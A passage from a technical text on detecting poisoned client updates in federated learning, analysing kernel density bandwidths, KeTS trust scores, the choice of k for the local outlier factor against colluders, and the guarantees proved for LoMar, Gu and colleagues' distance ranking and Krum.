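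A third approach varies the bandwidth across the data, making it wide where updates are sparse and narrow where they are crowded. In an early version from 1977, Breiman, Meisel and Purcell tied the width of the kernel around each point to that point's k-distance. An update's density then depends on its neighbours' bandwidths. In the example with distances r and 2r, the neighbours' bandwidth is r, so the score is 4.5 in any units and any number of dimensions.

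Schubert and colleagues instead use the bandwidth of the update whose density they are estimating, and set it to the mean distance to its neighbours. (Their printed formula takes the smaller of this mean and a tiny constant, but it must take the larger to prevent division by zero, as they intend.) The choice of bandwidth makes a great difference in high dimensions. The outlier's bandwidth is 2r and its neighbours' is r, so the exponential terms are all equal and cancel, leaving only the factors of h^d and a score of 2^d. Dropping those factors is safe with a constant bandwidth, but here it would reduce the score to 1 and the outlier would go undetected.

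The score 2^d contains no more information than the ratio 2, which LOF gives directly. Schubert and colleagues designed their method for low-dimensional data, where such powers are manageable. They also replace the simple ratio with the number of standard deviations by which an update's density falls below its neighbours' average, and average the result over a range of k. Wahid and Rao's later method, *RKDOS*, also adapts the kernel width and combines this with reverse neighbours.

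The next table compares the bandwidth rules for d = 201, the number of parameters for one label in the last layer of McMahan and colleagues' network. It assumes 100 clients and independent noise. One column is for a malicious update twice as far from honest updates as those updates are from each other, and the other is for an honest client with a quarter of the usual data.

| Bandwidth rule | Malicious update | Honest client with little data |
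|---|---|---|
| Silverman's rule | 10^285 | 10^142 |
| Median distance | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Each neighbour's k-distance | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| The update's own mean neighbour distance | 3 × 10^60 | 10^40 |

Every bandwidth rule ranks the two clients in the same order, and none makes the honest client look normal. The enormous scores only magnify the same distances, so they are not stronger evidence of an attack. A server can start with the median distance or the neighbours' k-distances, which at least give scores of a usable size. It should still try several multiples of the chosen bandwidth, such as a half, one and two, and check whether the same clients rank highest each time.

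### Kernel density on trust scores

The difficulties with high dimensions disappear if the server applies the kernel estimate to a single number per client. *KeTS* does this with a trust score based on how consistently each client has behaved over time. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. In each round, the server compares the client's new update with its previous one and calculates

D = (1 − cosine similarity) + Euclidean distance.

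It then subtracts 0.1 × D from the client's trust, down to a minimum of zero. For example, a client whose consecutive updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2 loses 0.03. A client with a similarity of 0.5 and a distance of 1.5 loses 0.2 and reaches zero after five such rounds. If the similarity is negative, trust drops to zero immediately, and the server never selects that client again.

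The server then fits a kernel density curve to the trust scores of all clients in the round. Groups of similar scores form peaks, and the low points between peaks separate the groups. The server keeps only the clients whose scores are above the last low point before 1. Each client's history determines its trust score, but the density curve still compares clients with one another.

The bandwidth h determines how many groups the server finds. Suppose four honest clients have trust scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, and two malicious clients have 0.50 and 0.52. With h = 0.05, the density curve has two peaks, and the server keeps the four honest clients. With h = 0.005, every client has its own peak, and the server keeps only the one at 0.96. With h = 0.3, the curve has a single peak and no low point to use as a boundary.

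KeTS sets the bandwidth with a scikit-learn function that finds the distance from each client's trust score to the farthest of its k nearest neighbours, then averages these distances over all clients. This average k-distance is a sensible choice in one dimension, although a few very low trust scores can widen the bandwidth.

The experiments used images of handwritten digits and clothing, distributed unequally among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server selected 80 clients per round. Under six untargeted attacks, accuracy with KeTS stayed above 82% on digits and 60% on clothing. Plain averaging without an attack reached 83.8% and 61.3%, so KeTS prevented nearly all of the damage. The low accuracy on clothing even without an attack suggests that the model was far from fully trained, so the results may not carry over to later stages of training.

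The tests also do not separate the effect of the kernel estimate from that of the trust scores. Malicious clients' trust often fell to zero, where any cut-off would have removed them. The kernel estimate matters most in the early rounds, when trust scores are still close together, and in slower attacks.

KeTS requires the same clients to take part repeatedly, so it suits a group of hospitals better than millions of phones. It also depends on attackers behaving inconsistently. It caught clients that started or stopped attacking partway through training, because either change made their consecutive updates point in different directions. But a client that mislabels the same examples in every round can send very consistent updates. The KeTS paper acknowledges that such a client would appear benign, and suggests adding a conventional robust rule, such as the median, to deal with it.

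## Choosing the number of neighbours

Every score described so far depends on k, the number of neighbours. If k is too small, malicious clients that send similar updates have only each other as neighbours, and they look like a normal group. If k is too large, an honest client from a small group has neighbours from outside that group, and it looks isolated. The server needs a k that avoids both errors, and sometimes no such k exists.

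### Why k must be at least the number of colluders

Suppose four honest clients send 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three colluding clients send 8, 8.1 and 8.2. The table gives the LOF scores for three values of k.

| k | Colluders' LOFs | Highest honest LOF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88, 1.33, 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.95 | 1.07 |

With k = 2, each colluder's neighbours are the other two, so LOF compares the colluders only with each other. Two of them look more typical than any honest client, and the third scores 1.33 only because of the spacing within the group. With k = 3, each colluder also has one honest neighbour, whose density is more than twice the colluder's. All three scores rise to 1.40, which is above every honest client's score but below Zhang and colleagues' cut-off of 1.5.

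Their repeated-removal step would not help here, because the first pass would remove no one. Their refined cut-off of about 1.28 would remove all three, but only if the preset distance bound allowed the refinement to run.

With k = 4, the density scores no longer distinguish colluders from honest clients. Each honest client has only three other honest clients near it, so its fourth neighbour is a colluder. The long distance to that colluder lowers the honest client's density to about the colluders' level. In this round, k = 3 is therefore the smallest value that gives each colluder an honest neighbour and the largest that gives honest clients only honest neighbours.

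### How many honest neighbours are enough

One honest neighbour is rarely enough when there are more than a few colluders. Suppose that f colluders send almost identical updates at a distance D from the honest group, and that k is at least f. Their LOF then follows in four steps:

1. Each colluder's neighbours are the other f − 1 colluders and k − f + 1 honest clients.
2. A colluder's k-distance is about D, because its farthest neighbours are honest.
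3. LOF replaces the tiny distances between colluders with this k-distance, so all of a colluder's reachability distances are about D.
4. If R is the typical reachability distance within the honest group, each honest neighbour is ρ = D/R times as dense as the colluder. The other colluders are exactly as dense as it is.

Averaging these ratios over the k neighbours gives

LOF ≈ (f − 1)/k + [(k − f + 1)/k] · ρ.

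In the example with k = 3, ρ is 5.1/2.33, or about 2.19, and the formula gives 1.40, as in the table. The formula is a special case of a theorem by Breunig and colleagues, which gives upper and lower bounds on LOF for a point whose neighbours come from several groups, with each group contributing in proportion to its share of the neighbours. Under the assumptions here, the two bounds are equal.

For a cut-off c below ρ, the colluders exceed the cut-off when

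k > (f − 1)(ρ − 1)/(ρ − c).

With ten colluders and a cut-off of 1.5, k must exceed 12 if ρ = 3, 18 if ρ = 2, and 54 if ρ = 1.6. If ρ is 1.5 or less, no value of k is large enough. Lowering the cut-off to 1.25 would reduce the requirement for ρ = 1.6 from 54 to about 15, but would cause more false alarms.

A convenient rule is to set k to twice the number of colluders, f. Slightly more than half of a colluder's neighbours are then honest, and any colluding group with ρ of 2 or more exceeds a cut-off of 1.5. If k equals f instead, ten colluders exceed the cut-off only when ρ is above 6.

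The formula assumes that the colluders' distances from each other are negligible, that all their honest neighbours are equally far away and equally dense, and that D is larger than those neighbours' k-distances. It also leaves out any colluders among the honest clients' own neighbours. It holds R constant, although a larger k includes more distant neighbours and so increases R. In the example, R rose from 1.5 at k = 2 to between 2.33 and 2.67 at k = 3. Real scores therefore improve more slowly with k than in the formula, unless the honest updates are all about equally far apart.

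### Why small honest groups limit k

The formula applies equally to honest clients. Suppose that a round has 20 clients, of which 12 form the main honest group, three are hospitals with a rare patient population, and five are colluders. The hospitals and the colluders are both at ρ = 3 from the main group, and they are too far from each other to be neighbours.

| k | LOF of the three hospitals | LOF of the five colluders |
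|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 3 | 1.67 | about 1 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.20 |

With a cut-off of 1.5, the server keeps the hospitals only if k is 2 or less and catches the colluders only if k is 6 or more, so no single value does both. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because the hospitals score higher than the colluders at every k above 2, as outsiders make up more of their neighbours. The server also can't tell from the distances alone which group is honest.

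Once k reaches 3, each hospital's k-distance extends to the main group, and LOF substitutes that distance for the shorter ones between hospitals, so the similarity of the hospitals' updates to each other makes little difference. To judge every honest client against its own group, the server needs a k smaller than the size of the smallest honest group. Even if all the honest clients form one group, k can't exceed n − f − 1, because each client has only that many other honest clients to be compared with.

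If the server has a record that certain clients serve an unusual population, it can send their updates to a person for review instead of discarding them automatically. The record must come from a reliable source, such as a hospital's registration, because an attacker could also claim to have unusual patients.

### Published rules for k

The published rules balance these limits differently. The next table applies each rule to a round of 100 updates, 20 of them from colluders, and shows the effect of using the resulting k with LOF. Krum and LoMar use other scores, but using LOF throughout makes the rules comparable.

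| Rule | k | Honest neighbours of each colluder | ρ above which colluders exceed 1.5 | Smallest honest group that can fill its own lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum: n − f − 2 | 78 | 59 | 1.66 | 79 |
| Zhang and colleagues: half the clients | 50 | 31 | 1.81 | 51 |
| Li and colleagues: at most 0.4 times the honest clients | 32 | 13 | 2.23 | 33 |
| Breunig and colleagues: a range up to the size of the largest outlying group | up to 20 | at most 1 | 11 | 21 |

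Krum sets k to two less than the number of honest clients. This is close to the largest possible value and suits Krum's assumption that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. A large k also limits what colluders gain from sending copies. If honest updates are a distance s apart, 20 identical malicious updates get the best score under Krum's k only when they are within about 1.15s of the honest ones, whereas with k = 20 they could be up to about 4.5s away.

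Zhang and colleagues want k to be at least f, the number of malicious clients, so that every malicious client has an honest neighbour. They also want k to be at most half the clients, so that honest clients are mostly each other's neighbours. They set k to this upper limit, which is practical because it requires only an honest majority, not an estimate of f. However, their analysis assumes that malicious models lie at varying distances from the honest group, and colluders can avoid this.

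Recalculating k after each removal adds a risk. With ten clients, four of them colluding, k starts at 5. If the first pass wrongly removes three honest clients, k falls to 3, and the colluders have only each other as neighbours. They then score about 1, so the server has no reason to remove them.

In LoMar, Li and colleagues cap k at the largest number of malicious clients they expect, but that number is more useful as a lower limit. With 100 honest and 40 malicious clients, even the largest permitted k of 40 gives each colluder just one honest neighbour. They also say that k should be much smaller than the number of clients, which is hard to reconcile with a k of 40 for 140 clients.

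LoMar's kernel score also needs more honest neighbours than LOF because, unlike LOF, it does not replace the short distances between colluders with larger ones. In the earlier example with three identical malicious updates at a distance of 2s and k = 5, the kernel score was 1.16 with a bandwidth of s, while LOF would be 1.6.

### Using a range of values

Breunig and colleagues calculate LOF for every k in a range and keep each point's highest score, to avoid relying on one k. They recommend starting the range at 10 or more. In their test on normally distributed data, the spread of the scores stabilised only from about k = 10. Even in uniformly distributed data, which should contain no outliers, some points scored well above 1 when k was smaller than 10.

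The lower end of the range also determines how large a group must be for other points to count as outliers relative to it. A lower end of 10 to 20 worked well on most of the datasets tested. The upper end is the size of the largest group whose members should all count as possible outliers. For a server, this is the largest number of colluders it should catch, but the formula above shows that the range should extend well beyond that number.

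An example in the paper shows why a single large k is not a safe substitute. It contains groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The group of 10 stands out strongly for k between 10 and 35. From k = 36, points in the group of 35 start to have neighbours in the group of 10, and the two groups then behave much alike. From k = 45, the neighbourhoods of both groups include points from the group of 500, and the group of 35 starts to stand out too. If the smallest group were colluders and the middle one were honest clients with unusual data, a k of about 40 would be a poor choice, although both smaller and larger values would expose the colluders.

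Breunig and colleagues take the maximum score over a range of k because the minimum can hide an outlier completely and the average dilutes its score. In the seven-client example, the maximum over k = 2, 3 and 4 is 1.40 for every colluder and 1.10 for the highest honest client, so it separates the two groups despite the failures at k = 2 and k = 4. But the maximum also keeps every false alarm, including the high scores of a small honest group when the range extends beyond the group's size. A range also gives honest clients more chances to score high, so a cut-off chosen for a single value of k will produce more false alarms.

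The machine-learning library Weka implements this method with a default range of 10 to 40 neighbours, according to its documentation page *public class LOF*. In the example with three groups, the method would flag the group of 10 but not the group of 35 if it used this range. The range is unsuitable for a round with 20 clients because each client has only 19 possible neighbours.

### Evidence on sensitivity to k

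The largest study of the question comes from general outlier detection. Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016), in *On the evaluation of unsupervised outlier detection*, tested 12 nearest-neighbour methods, including k-distance, mean distance, LOF and COF. They used variants of 23 datasets and k from 1 to 100, making 1,300,758 runs in total. They conclude that comparisons of methods must cover a wide range of k to avoid misleading results. One method can appear better than another simply because the chosen k suits it.

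The effect of k also depends on the score. Campos and colleagues note that LOF becomes less local as k grows, and makes almost the same comparison for every point when k approaches the size of the dataset. This matters in federated training, where half the clients may be only five. Campos and colleagues also describe the total distance to the k neighbours, which ranks points as the mean distance does, as less sensitive to k than the k-distance. That stability helps little against colluders, because sending copies of an update lowers their total distance but does not lower their k-distance once k reaches f.

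These benchmarks provide little evidence about collusion. Researchers made many of the datasets from classification problems by keeping only a small random sample of one class as outliers. Campos and colleagues explain that outliers this rare cannot form a group that ordinary clustering would find. Colluding clients do form such a group, so a k that performs well on the benchmarks may be too small for a server. Campos and colleagues published graphs of all the results with the data, so readers can examine the effect of k on a particular dataset.

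A server also can't choose k the way a benchmark study can. All the measures in the study need labels that identify the true outliers. Campos and colleagues knew of only one published measure that doesn't, and it was very slow to compute. *Comparison of outlier detection methods on astronomical image data* (2020), which calls k the most important setting for LOF, uses a simpler check, the fraction of objects found with one setting that are also found with another. A server can compute the same fraction for flagged clients. If the list changes completely between k = 10 and k = 12, the result probably reflects chance variation. Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence, because colluders can be missing from both.

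### Automatic tuning

Breunig and colleagues' guidelines give a range but do not identify the best k within it. Xu, Kakde and Chaudhuri (2019), in *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor*, proposed choosing the k that separates flagged and unflagged points most clearly. If the server expects m malicious clients, the method works as follows:

1. For each k, it calculates the logarithm of every client's LOF.
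2. It takes the m clients with the highest scores and the m clients with the next highest.
3. It calculates T = (difference between the two groups' means) / √[(sum of their variances)/m].
4. It chooses the k with the largest T.

The second group contains only the unflagged points closest to the cut-off, because those are the hardest to separate. If m is unknown, the method repeats the calculation for several values of m and compares the results using a statistical distribution that accounts for the different group sizes.

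On three small datasets, the method chose k = 16 for points in two polygons, k = 48 for points in two balls, and k = 14 for measurements from a metal-etching machine. The F1 scores were 0.981, 0.930 and 0.844 respectively, compared with the best values of 0.982, 0.939 and 0.844 on the grids that the researchers searched. The chosen k varied widely, which suggests that a single default would not suit every dataset.

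However, Xu and colleagues tuned the method on data without anomalies and tested it on new data that contained some, whereas a server would usually have to tune k on the same updates it is screening. The seven-client example shows how much the guess for m matters in that case. With m = 3, T is 1.3 for k = 2, 5.1 for k = 3 and 2.2 for k = 4, so the method correctly chooses 3. With m = 2, T is exactly 1 for all three values, so the method cannot choose between them. The tie is partly due to the example's regular spacing, but variances calculated from two or three clients are unreliable anyway.

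In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) instead learn from other datasets. Their system, HPOD, records how well many settings performed on labelled benchmarks and uses this to predict which will work on a new, unlabelled dataset. They report an average improvement of 58% over LOF's default settings. However, HPOD learns only from its benchmarks, so a server using it to tune k against colluders would need benchmarks made from model updates with simulated collusion.

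### A procedure for 20, 100 and 1,000 updates

For a server that uses LOF, the limits above suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose f, the largest number of colluders to plan for in one round.
2. Start with k = 2f, or 10 if that is larger.
3. Check that k is no more than n − f − 1. This is always possible with k = 2f if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. If more are, use n − f − 1 and accept that only more distant colluders will be caught.
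4. Compare k with the size of the smallest honest group that is likely to occur. If k is not smaller, don't exclude members of that group automatically.
5. Repeat the scoring with k about a third lower and a third higher, within the limit in step 3, and examine any client whose result changes.

The number of malicious clients varies from round to round if the server samples clients at random. If 10% of a large population is malicious, a round of 20 clients contains two malicious ones on average, but about one round in 23 contains five or more. The table therefore sets f to the average plus two standard deviations, rounded to a whole number. It also shows what happens if the server does not know f and uses half the clients instead.

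| Updates, n | f | k = 2f | ρ above which colluders exceed 1.5 | k = n/2 | ρ above which colluders exceed 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 1.83 | 10 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 16 | 32 | 1.94 | 50 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 238 | 1.99 | 500 | 1.65 |

With 20 updates, both methods give k = 10, with little room to adjust it. Any honest group with fewer than 11 members is at risk of being flagged, so the server should treat a flag as a reason to investigate unless it knows the clients have similar data.

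With 100 updates, k = 50 (half the clients) is a reasonable starting point when f is unknown and the honest clients form one large group. If they may instead form groups of 33 to 50, k = 32 is safer, although it misses some colluders that k = 50 would catch.

When choosing k for 1,000 updates, the number of clients an attacker can control matters more than a fixed percentage. An attacker who has to buy and register each phone might control 20. In that case, k = 40 is enough for ρ = 2 and does not penalise honest groups of 41 or more. Using k = 500 as a precaution would risk penalising every honest group of 500 or fewer.

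When f is unknown in a large round, the server can also calculate LOF for many values of k and record the smallest k at which each client's score exceeds the cut-off. This takes little extra computation once the server has the table of distances. At ρ = 3 and a cut-off of 1.5, a lone client's score exceeds the cut-off at every k, scores in a group of ten exceed it from about k = 13, and scores in a group of 300 from about k = 399. The operator can then consider whether an attacker could plausibly control 300 phones, or whether those phones belong to people who type in another language.

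## What is proved about the scores

A mathematical guarantee helps a server only if its assumptions hold in a round of training and its bounds are informative for, say, 100 updates. Some theorems are about the accuracy of a density estimate, others are about the ranking of updates, and Krum's is only about the direction in which the model moves.

### Estimating the density

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry proved that the nearest-neighbour density estimate is consistent for continuous densities, meaning that it approaches the true density as the number of updates n grows, provided that k also grows and k/n shrinks to zero. Chance variation averages out as k grows, and the shrinking k/n keeps the ball around each update small, so that the density is nearly constant inside it.

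Consistency does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence. *Optimal rates for k-NN density and mode estimation* (Dasgupta and Kpotufe, 2014) bounds the error at every point simultaneously, assuming that the points are independent draws from one distribution. If the density is Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes faster than some fixed rate, the best k is of order n^(2/(d + 2)), and the error is then of order n^(−1/(d + 2)). No method can guarantee a better rate for all such densities. The table applies these formulas to 100 updates, ignoring constants.

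| Dimension d | Best k | Error | Increase in n needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.32 | 16 times |
| 14 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 65,536 times |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.995 | 4 × 10^301 times |

With d = 1,000 parameters, collecting more updates hardly reduces the error. The best k also falls to about 1, because even the nearest neighbours are so far away that the density changes within the ball that reaches them. But k must exceed the number of colluders. Assuming the density is twice differentiable barely helps, since the error at d = 1,000 is still 0.99.

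The constants are also large. The upper bound on the estimate requires k ≥ 4C², where C = 16 · log(2/δ) · √(d · log n) and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a model with a single parameter and δ = 0.05, k must be at least 64,000 when there are 100 updates. Since k cannot exceed the number of updates, n, the condition cannot be met with fewer than about 168,000 updates. Even then, the bound allows the estimate to be twice the true density.

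Detectors rank updates by distance rather than by estimated density. In d = 1,000 dimensions, a 32% error in the density corresponds to an error of only about 0.03% in the k-distance, so a theorem about ranking updates by distance can give a stronger guarantee than one about estimating density.

### Ranking updates by distance

Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, proved a theorem of this kind. They use Huber's contamination model, in which each update is an independent draw that comes from a malicious distribution with probability ε and from an honest one otherwise. The theorem puts almost no restriction on the malicious distribution, but it makes two assumptions about the honest one:

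- Honest updates lie in a bounded region that does not overlap the region of malicious updates.
- The ball of radius r around an honest update contains at least a share a · r^b of the honest distribution, or all of it. The exponent b acts as the intrinsic dimension, and a is larger deep inside the honest region than near its edge.

If k/n is greater than ε, every honest update far enough inside the honest region has a smaller k-distance than every malicious update. The same holds for the mean distance and for the root mean square distance, which ranks updates as the Krum score does when both use the same k. Mistakes can occur only near the edge of the honest region, where updates from honest clients with unusual data are likely to fall. The guarantee extends closer to the edge when the gap between the honest and malicious regions is wider.

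A ball of radius [(k/n) / (a(1 − ε))]^(1/b) around an honest update contains at least a share k/n of all updates, so the honest update's k-distance is at most this radius. Malicious updates make up a share ε, so if k/n is larger than ε, a malicious update cannot fill its neighbour list with other malicious updates, and its k-distance is at least as large as the gap. The ranking is therefore correct if the gap exceeds the radius. If k/n is below ε, malicious clients can send copies of one update, fill each other's neighbour lists and get a score of zero.

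For example, suppose honest updates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% of clients send one malicious value above 1. The table gives the gap that the theorem requires for the malicious clients to rank above every honest client, ignoring chance variation.

| k/n | k-distance | Root mean square distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
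| 88% (Krum's k for n = 100 and f = 10) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

When k is barely above the number of colluders, the mean distance needs a gap three times as wide as the k-distance does, because copies lower it. When k is very large, honest clients at the edge have neighbours across the whole group, and the k-distance needs a gap almost as wide as the group itself. (The paper's printed formula for the mean and root mean square distances has a negative exponent where its own derivation gives a positive one. The table uses the positive exponent.)

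The required gap also grows with the intrinsic dimension b. Let R be the radius at which, under the second assumption, a ball around any honest update contains all the other honest updates. With 10% of clients malicious and k/n = 20%, the required gap for the k-distance is 0.22R for b = 1, 0.90R for b = 14 and more than 0.99R for b = 1,000. When b is large, the theorem therefore covers every honest client only if the malicious updates are about as far from the honest updates as the honest updates can be from each other.

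Chance variation increases the required gap further. Gu and colleagues bound the difference between each update's measured score and its expected value. The bound relies on a third assumption, that the k-distance changes smoothly with k. For updates in the round itself, it does not depend on the number of parameters. In the example with k/n = 20%, a guarantee with 95% confidence requires a gap of at least 2.3, more than twice the width of the honest group, when there are 100 updates. With 10,000 updates, the required gap falls to about 0.34.

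Huber's model suits random faults better than attacks, because colluding attackers who can see the honest updates do not choose their own independently. Clients with different data can still fit the model if the server samples them at random from a large population, because the honest distribution can then be a mixture of client types. A fixed group of ten hospitals is harder to fit. The bounded region is also restrictive, because it excludes Gaussian noise and therefore the normally distributed data that the paper uses to illustrate the theorem.

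The theorem covers plain distances but not LOF, and it does not imply that plain distances work better. In the paper's experiments, the mean distance had an AUC of 0.98 on medical data with 30 features, compared with 0.81 for LOF. On recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, LOF did better, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.68 for the mean distance.

### Bounds on the local outlier factor

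The bounds on LOF need no assumption about where the updates come from. Breunig and colleagues included bounds of this kind in their original paper, and Zhang and colleagues state them for clients. Let x_min and x_max be the smallest and largest reachability distances from a client to its neighbours. Let y_min and y_max be the smallest and largest reachability distances from those neighbours to their own neighbours. Then

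x_min / y_max ≤ LOF ≤ x_max / y_min.

These bounds follow from the definition of LOF as an average of ratios. Each ratio divides the mean of the x distances by the mean of the y distances, and a mean always lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged.

In the earlier round with k = 2, four honest clients sent values from 0 to 3, four more sent values from 40 to 70, and a malicious client sent 8. The malicious client's reachability distances are 5 and 6, while those of its neighbours range from 1 to 2. Its LOF must therefore lie between 2.5 and 6, and it is in fact 3.67. Every honest client's LOF must lie between 0.5 and 2, so any cut-off between 2 and 2.5 is guaranteed to separate the malicious client from the others.

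The bounds on LOF are much less informative when malicious clients send similar updates. In the example of repeated removal, six honest clients sent the values 0 to 5, and the malicious clients sent 9, 11, 13 and 14.5. The first-pass bounds for the client that sent 11 are 0.52 and 3.5, so they do not establish whether its LOF is above 1.

This happens whenever two clients are in each other's neighbour lists. Call them A and B:

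1. The reachability distance from A to B equals B's k-distance, because A is no farther away than B's k-th neighbour. So x_min for A is at most B's k-distance.
2. B's reachability distance to its own k-th neighbour is at least B's k-distance. So y_max for A is at least that large.
3. The lower bound for A, x_min / y_max, is therefore at most 1.

These bounds can prove that a client is an outlier only if none of its neighbours has it as a neighbour. Two colluders can prevent such a proof by sending similar updates, although their actual scores may still be high.

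Zhang and colleagues also state a simpler result for honest clients. If the largest reachability distance within a dense honest group is 1 + e times the smallest, every member's LOF lies between 1/(1 + e) and 1 + e. For example, if the distances range from 10 to 11, the scores lie between 0.91 and 1.1.

This result also requires the members' neighbours, and their neighbours' neighbours, to belong to the group. When k = 4 in the round with two honest groups, the reachability distances among the clients that sent 40 to 70 range from 32 to 62. If the result applied, their LOF would be at most 1.94, but it is 2.56 because each has the malicious client as a neighbour. The theorem requires the group to be dense but does not define "dense" numerically, so a server cannot easily check whether the result applies.

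### Does an honest majority make malicious clients sparser?

To show that malicious clients score higher than honest ones, Zhang and colleagues need more than a bound on LOF: each malicious client must also have a lower local density than its honest neighbours. They observe that malicious models tend to be scattered at varying distances from the honest group, but in a lemma they present the lower density as a consequence of their assumption that most clients are honest.

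An honest majority does not guarantee that LOF can separate colluders from honest clients. Suppose that six honest clients have unequal data and send 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, while four colluders send 58, 59, 60 and 61. Let k = 5, which is half the total, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Each colluder has two honest neighbours, 40 and 50, but its local density is higher than theirs. The colluders' LOFs are between 0.94 and 0.97, and the honest clients' are between 0.99 and 1.46. Any cut-off that flags the colluders would therefore flag every honest client too.

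An honest majority guarantees only that malicious clients cannot fill each other's neighbour lists when k is half the number of clients. Whether malicious updates also lie in sparser regions than honest ones depends on how similar the honest updates are and on what the attackers send.

Zhang and colleagues' remaining theorem is that repeated removal can expose malicious clients that the first pass missed. They support it with a lemma that the lower bound on a remaining malicious client's LOF never falls. But a rising lower bound does not guarantee a rising score, and removal also reduces k.

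In another round of ten clients, six honest updates are a distance of 1 from each other. Three colluding clients send nearly identical malicious updates, about 1.8 from the honest ones, and a fourth malicious update is very far from all the others. With k = 5, each colluder has two colluding neighbours and three honest ones, so its LOF is (2 · 1 + 3 · 1.8)/5 = 1.48. The first pass, with a cut-off of 1.5, removes only the distant client. Nine clients remain, so k falls to 4, and each colluder now has two colluding neighbours and two honest ones. Its LOF drops to (2 · 1 + 2 · 1.8)/4 = 1.40, so removing the distant attacker makes the colluders harder to detect.

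### LoMar's bound on false alarms

For LoMar's kernel score F, Li and colleagues bound the probability that an honest update scores above a cut-off c. They assume that an update's k neighbours are spread uniformly within a ball around it. If the ball has volume V and the kernel has bandwidth h, the bound for a single parameter is

P(F > c) ≤ exp{−4π(c − 1)²(k + 1)²h² / [k(2k + c + 1)²V²]}.

(The paper's main text has h where its appendix has h². The two agree for a single parameter if h in the main text means the squared bandwidth.)

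The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity can differ from its expected value when no single input affects it much. Here the inputs are the positions of the neighbours, and moving one neighbour changes the density estimate by only a limited amount.

Suppose the cut-off is 2 and the bandwidth equals the ball's radius, so that V = 2h. The bound on the false positive rate is then 0.93 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 100, which guarantees almost nothing. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, the server would need a cut-off of about 9.6 for k = 10 and 22.6 for k = 100. The bound gets weaker as k grows, even though using more neighbours should make the density estimate more stable.

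One step of the proof also fails at this bandwidth. It sets the expected density estimate to 1/V, which is 0.5 divided by the radius. A Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth equals the radius peaks at about 0.4 divided by the radius, and an average of such kernels cannot exceed that peak. The step is nearly correct if the bandwidth is a third of the radius, because almost all of the kernel then fits inside the ball, but this raises the bound for k = 10 to 0.992.

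The error makes the formula give impossibly low false positive rates when the number of dimensions, d, is large. With the bandwidth equal to the radius, the factor h²/V² becomes h^(2d)/V², which is enormous because a ball of radius 1 has a tiny volume in many dimensions. For one of LoMar's blocks of 785 parameters, the formula would put the false positive rate at practically zero for any cut-off above 1. A server should not rely on this figure, because it comes from an incorrect step.

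A second theorem in the paper is meant to justify a cut-off of 1. It shows that when updates are uniformly distributed, the expected distance from an update to its neighbours equals the expected distance among those neighbours, so the ratio of the two is 1. Li and colleagues treat 1 as the boundary of the honest updates, although it describes a typical honest update.

Neither theorem bounds how many attacks LoMar misses. Such a bound would require an assumption about where malicious updates lie, and the proofs include none.

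### Krum's resilience theorem

Blanchard and colleagues set a different goal for Krum. The gradient g is the direction in which the model's average loss changes fastest, and each honest client sends a noisy estimate of it. The server's rule is Byzantine resilient if the update it selects satisfies two conditions, whatever the f malicious clients send:

- On average, the selected update points in roughly the right direction. If F is the selected update, the inner product of its expected value with g must be at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², for some angle α below 90°.
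- The selected update is not too erratic. The averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ must stay within limits set by the honest estimates.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum is Byzantine resilient if the honest estimates are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, n > 2f + 2, and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where √d · σ is the typical length of the noise in an honest estimate and

η(n, f) = √{2[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)]}.

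The sine of α is the left side of the condition divided by ‖g‖, so noisier estimates allow a larger error in direction.

The difficult case is when Krum selects a malicious update. That update's score must be no higher than any honest client's. Krum discards the f + 1 largest distances, so distant malicious updates cannot inflate the honest scores. How far the selected update can be from the honest ones therefore depends only on how far apart the honest ones are. If honest updates are close together and close to g, the selected one must also be close to g.

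For n = 50 and f = 10, η is about 19.6, so the gradient must be nearly 20 times as long as the noise in one client's estimate. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the noise had a length of about 1,000, so the theorem would require the common part of the updates to have a length of about 19,600, but its length was 100.

Clients can reduce the noise by using more training examples, since averaging over a batch divides σ by the square root of the batch size. The table shows how many examples each client would need if the noise from a single example were ten times as long as the gradient.

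| Clients, n | Malicious, f | η | Examples needed per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 3,600 |
| 50 | 0 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 19.6 | 38,600 |
| 50 | 23 | 119.9 | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | 130,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 330.2 | 10.9 million |

The requirement is high even without malicious clients, and it grows with the number of clients when the malicious share stays fixed. This is partly because the proof adds a separate error bound for every client that Krum might select, although Krum selects only one. Krum may therefore work under much noisier conditions than the theorem covers. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether η could be smaller and whether n > 2f + 2 is the best possible condition.

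The theorem also extends to the version of Multi-Krum that repeats the selection, but only when the number of clients n is large enough. Removing a selected update leaves fewer clients, which can increase η. With 11 clients, three of them malicious, η is 8.4 for the first selection and 9.1 for the second.

### What Krum's condition demands late in training

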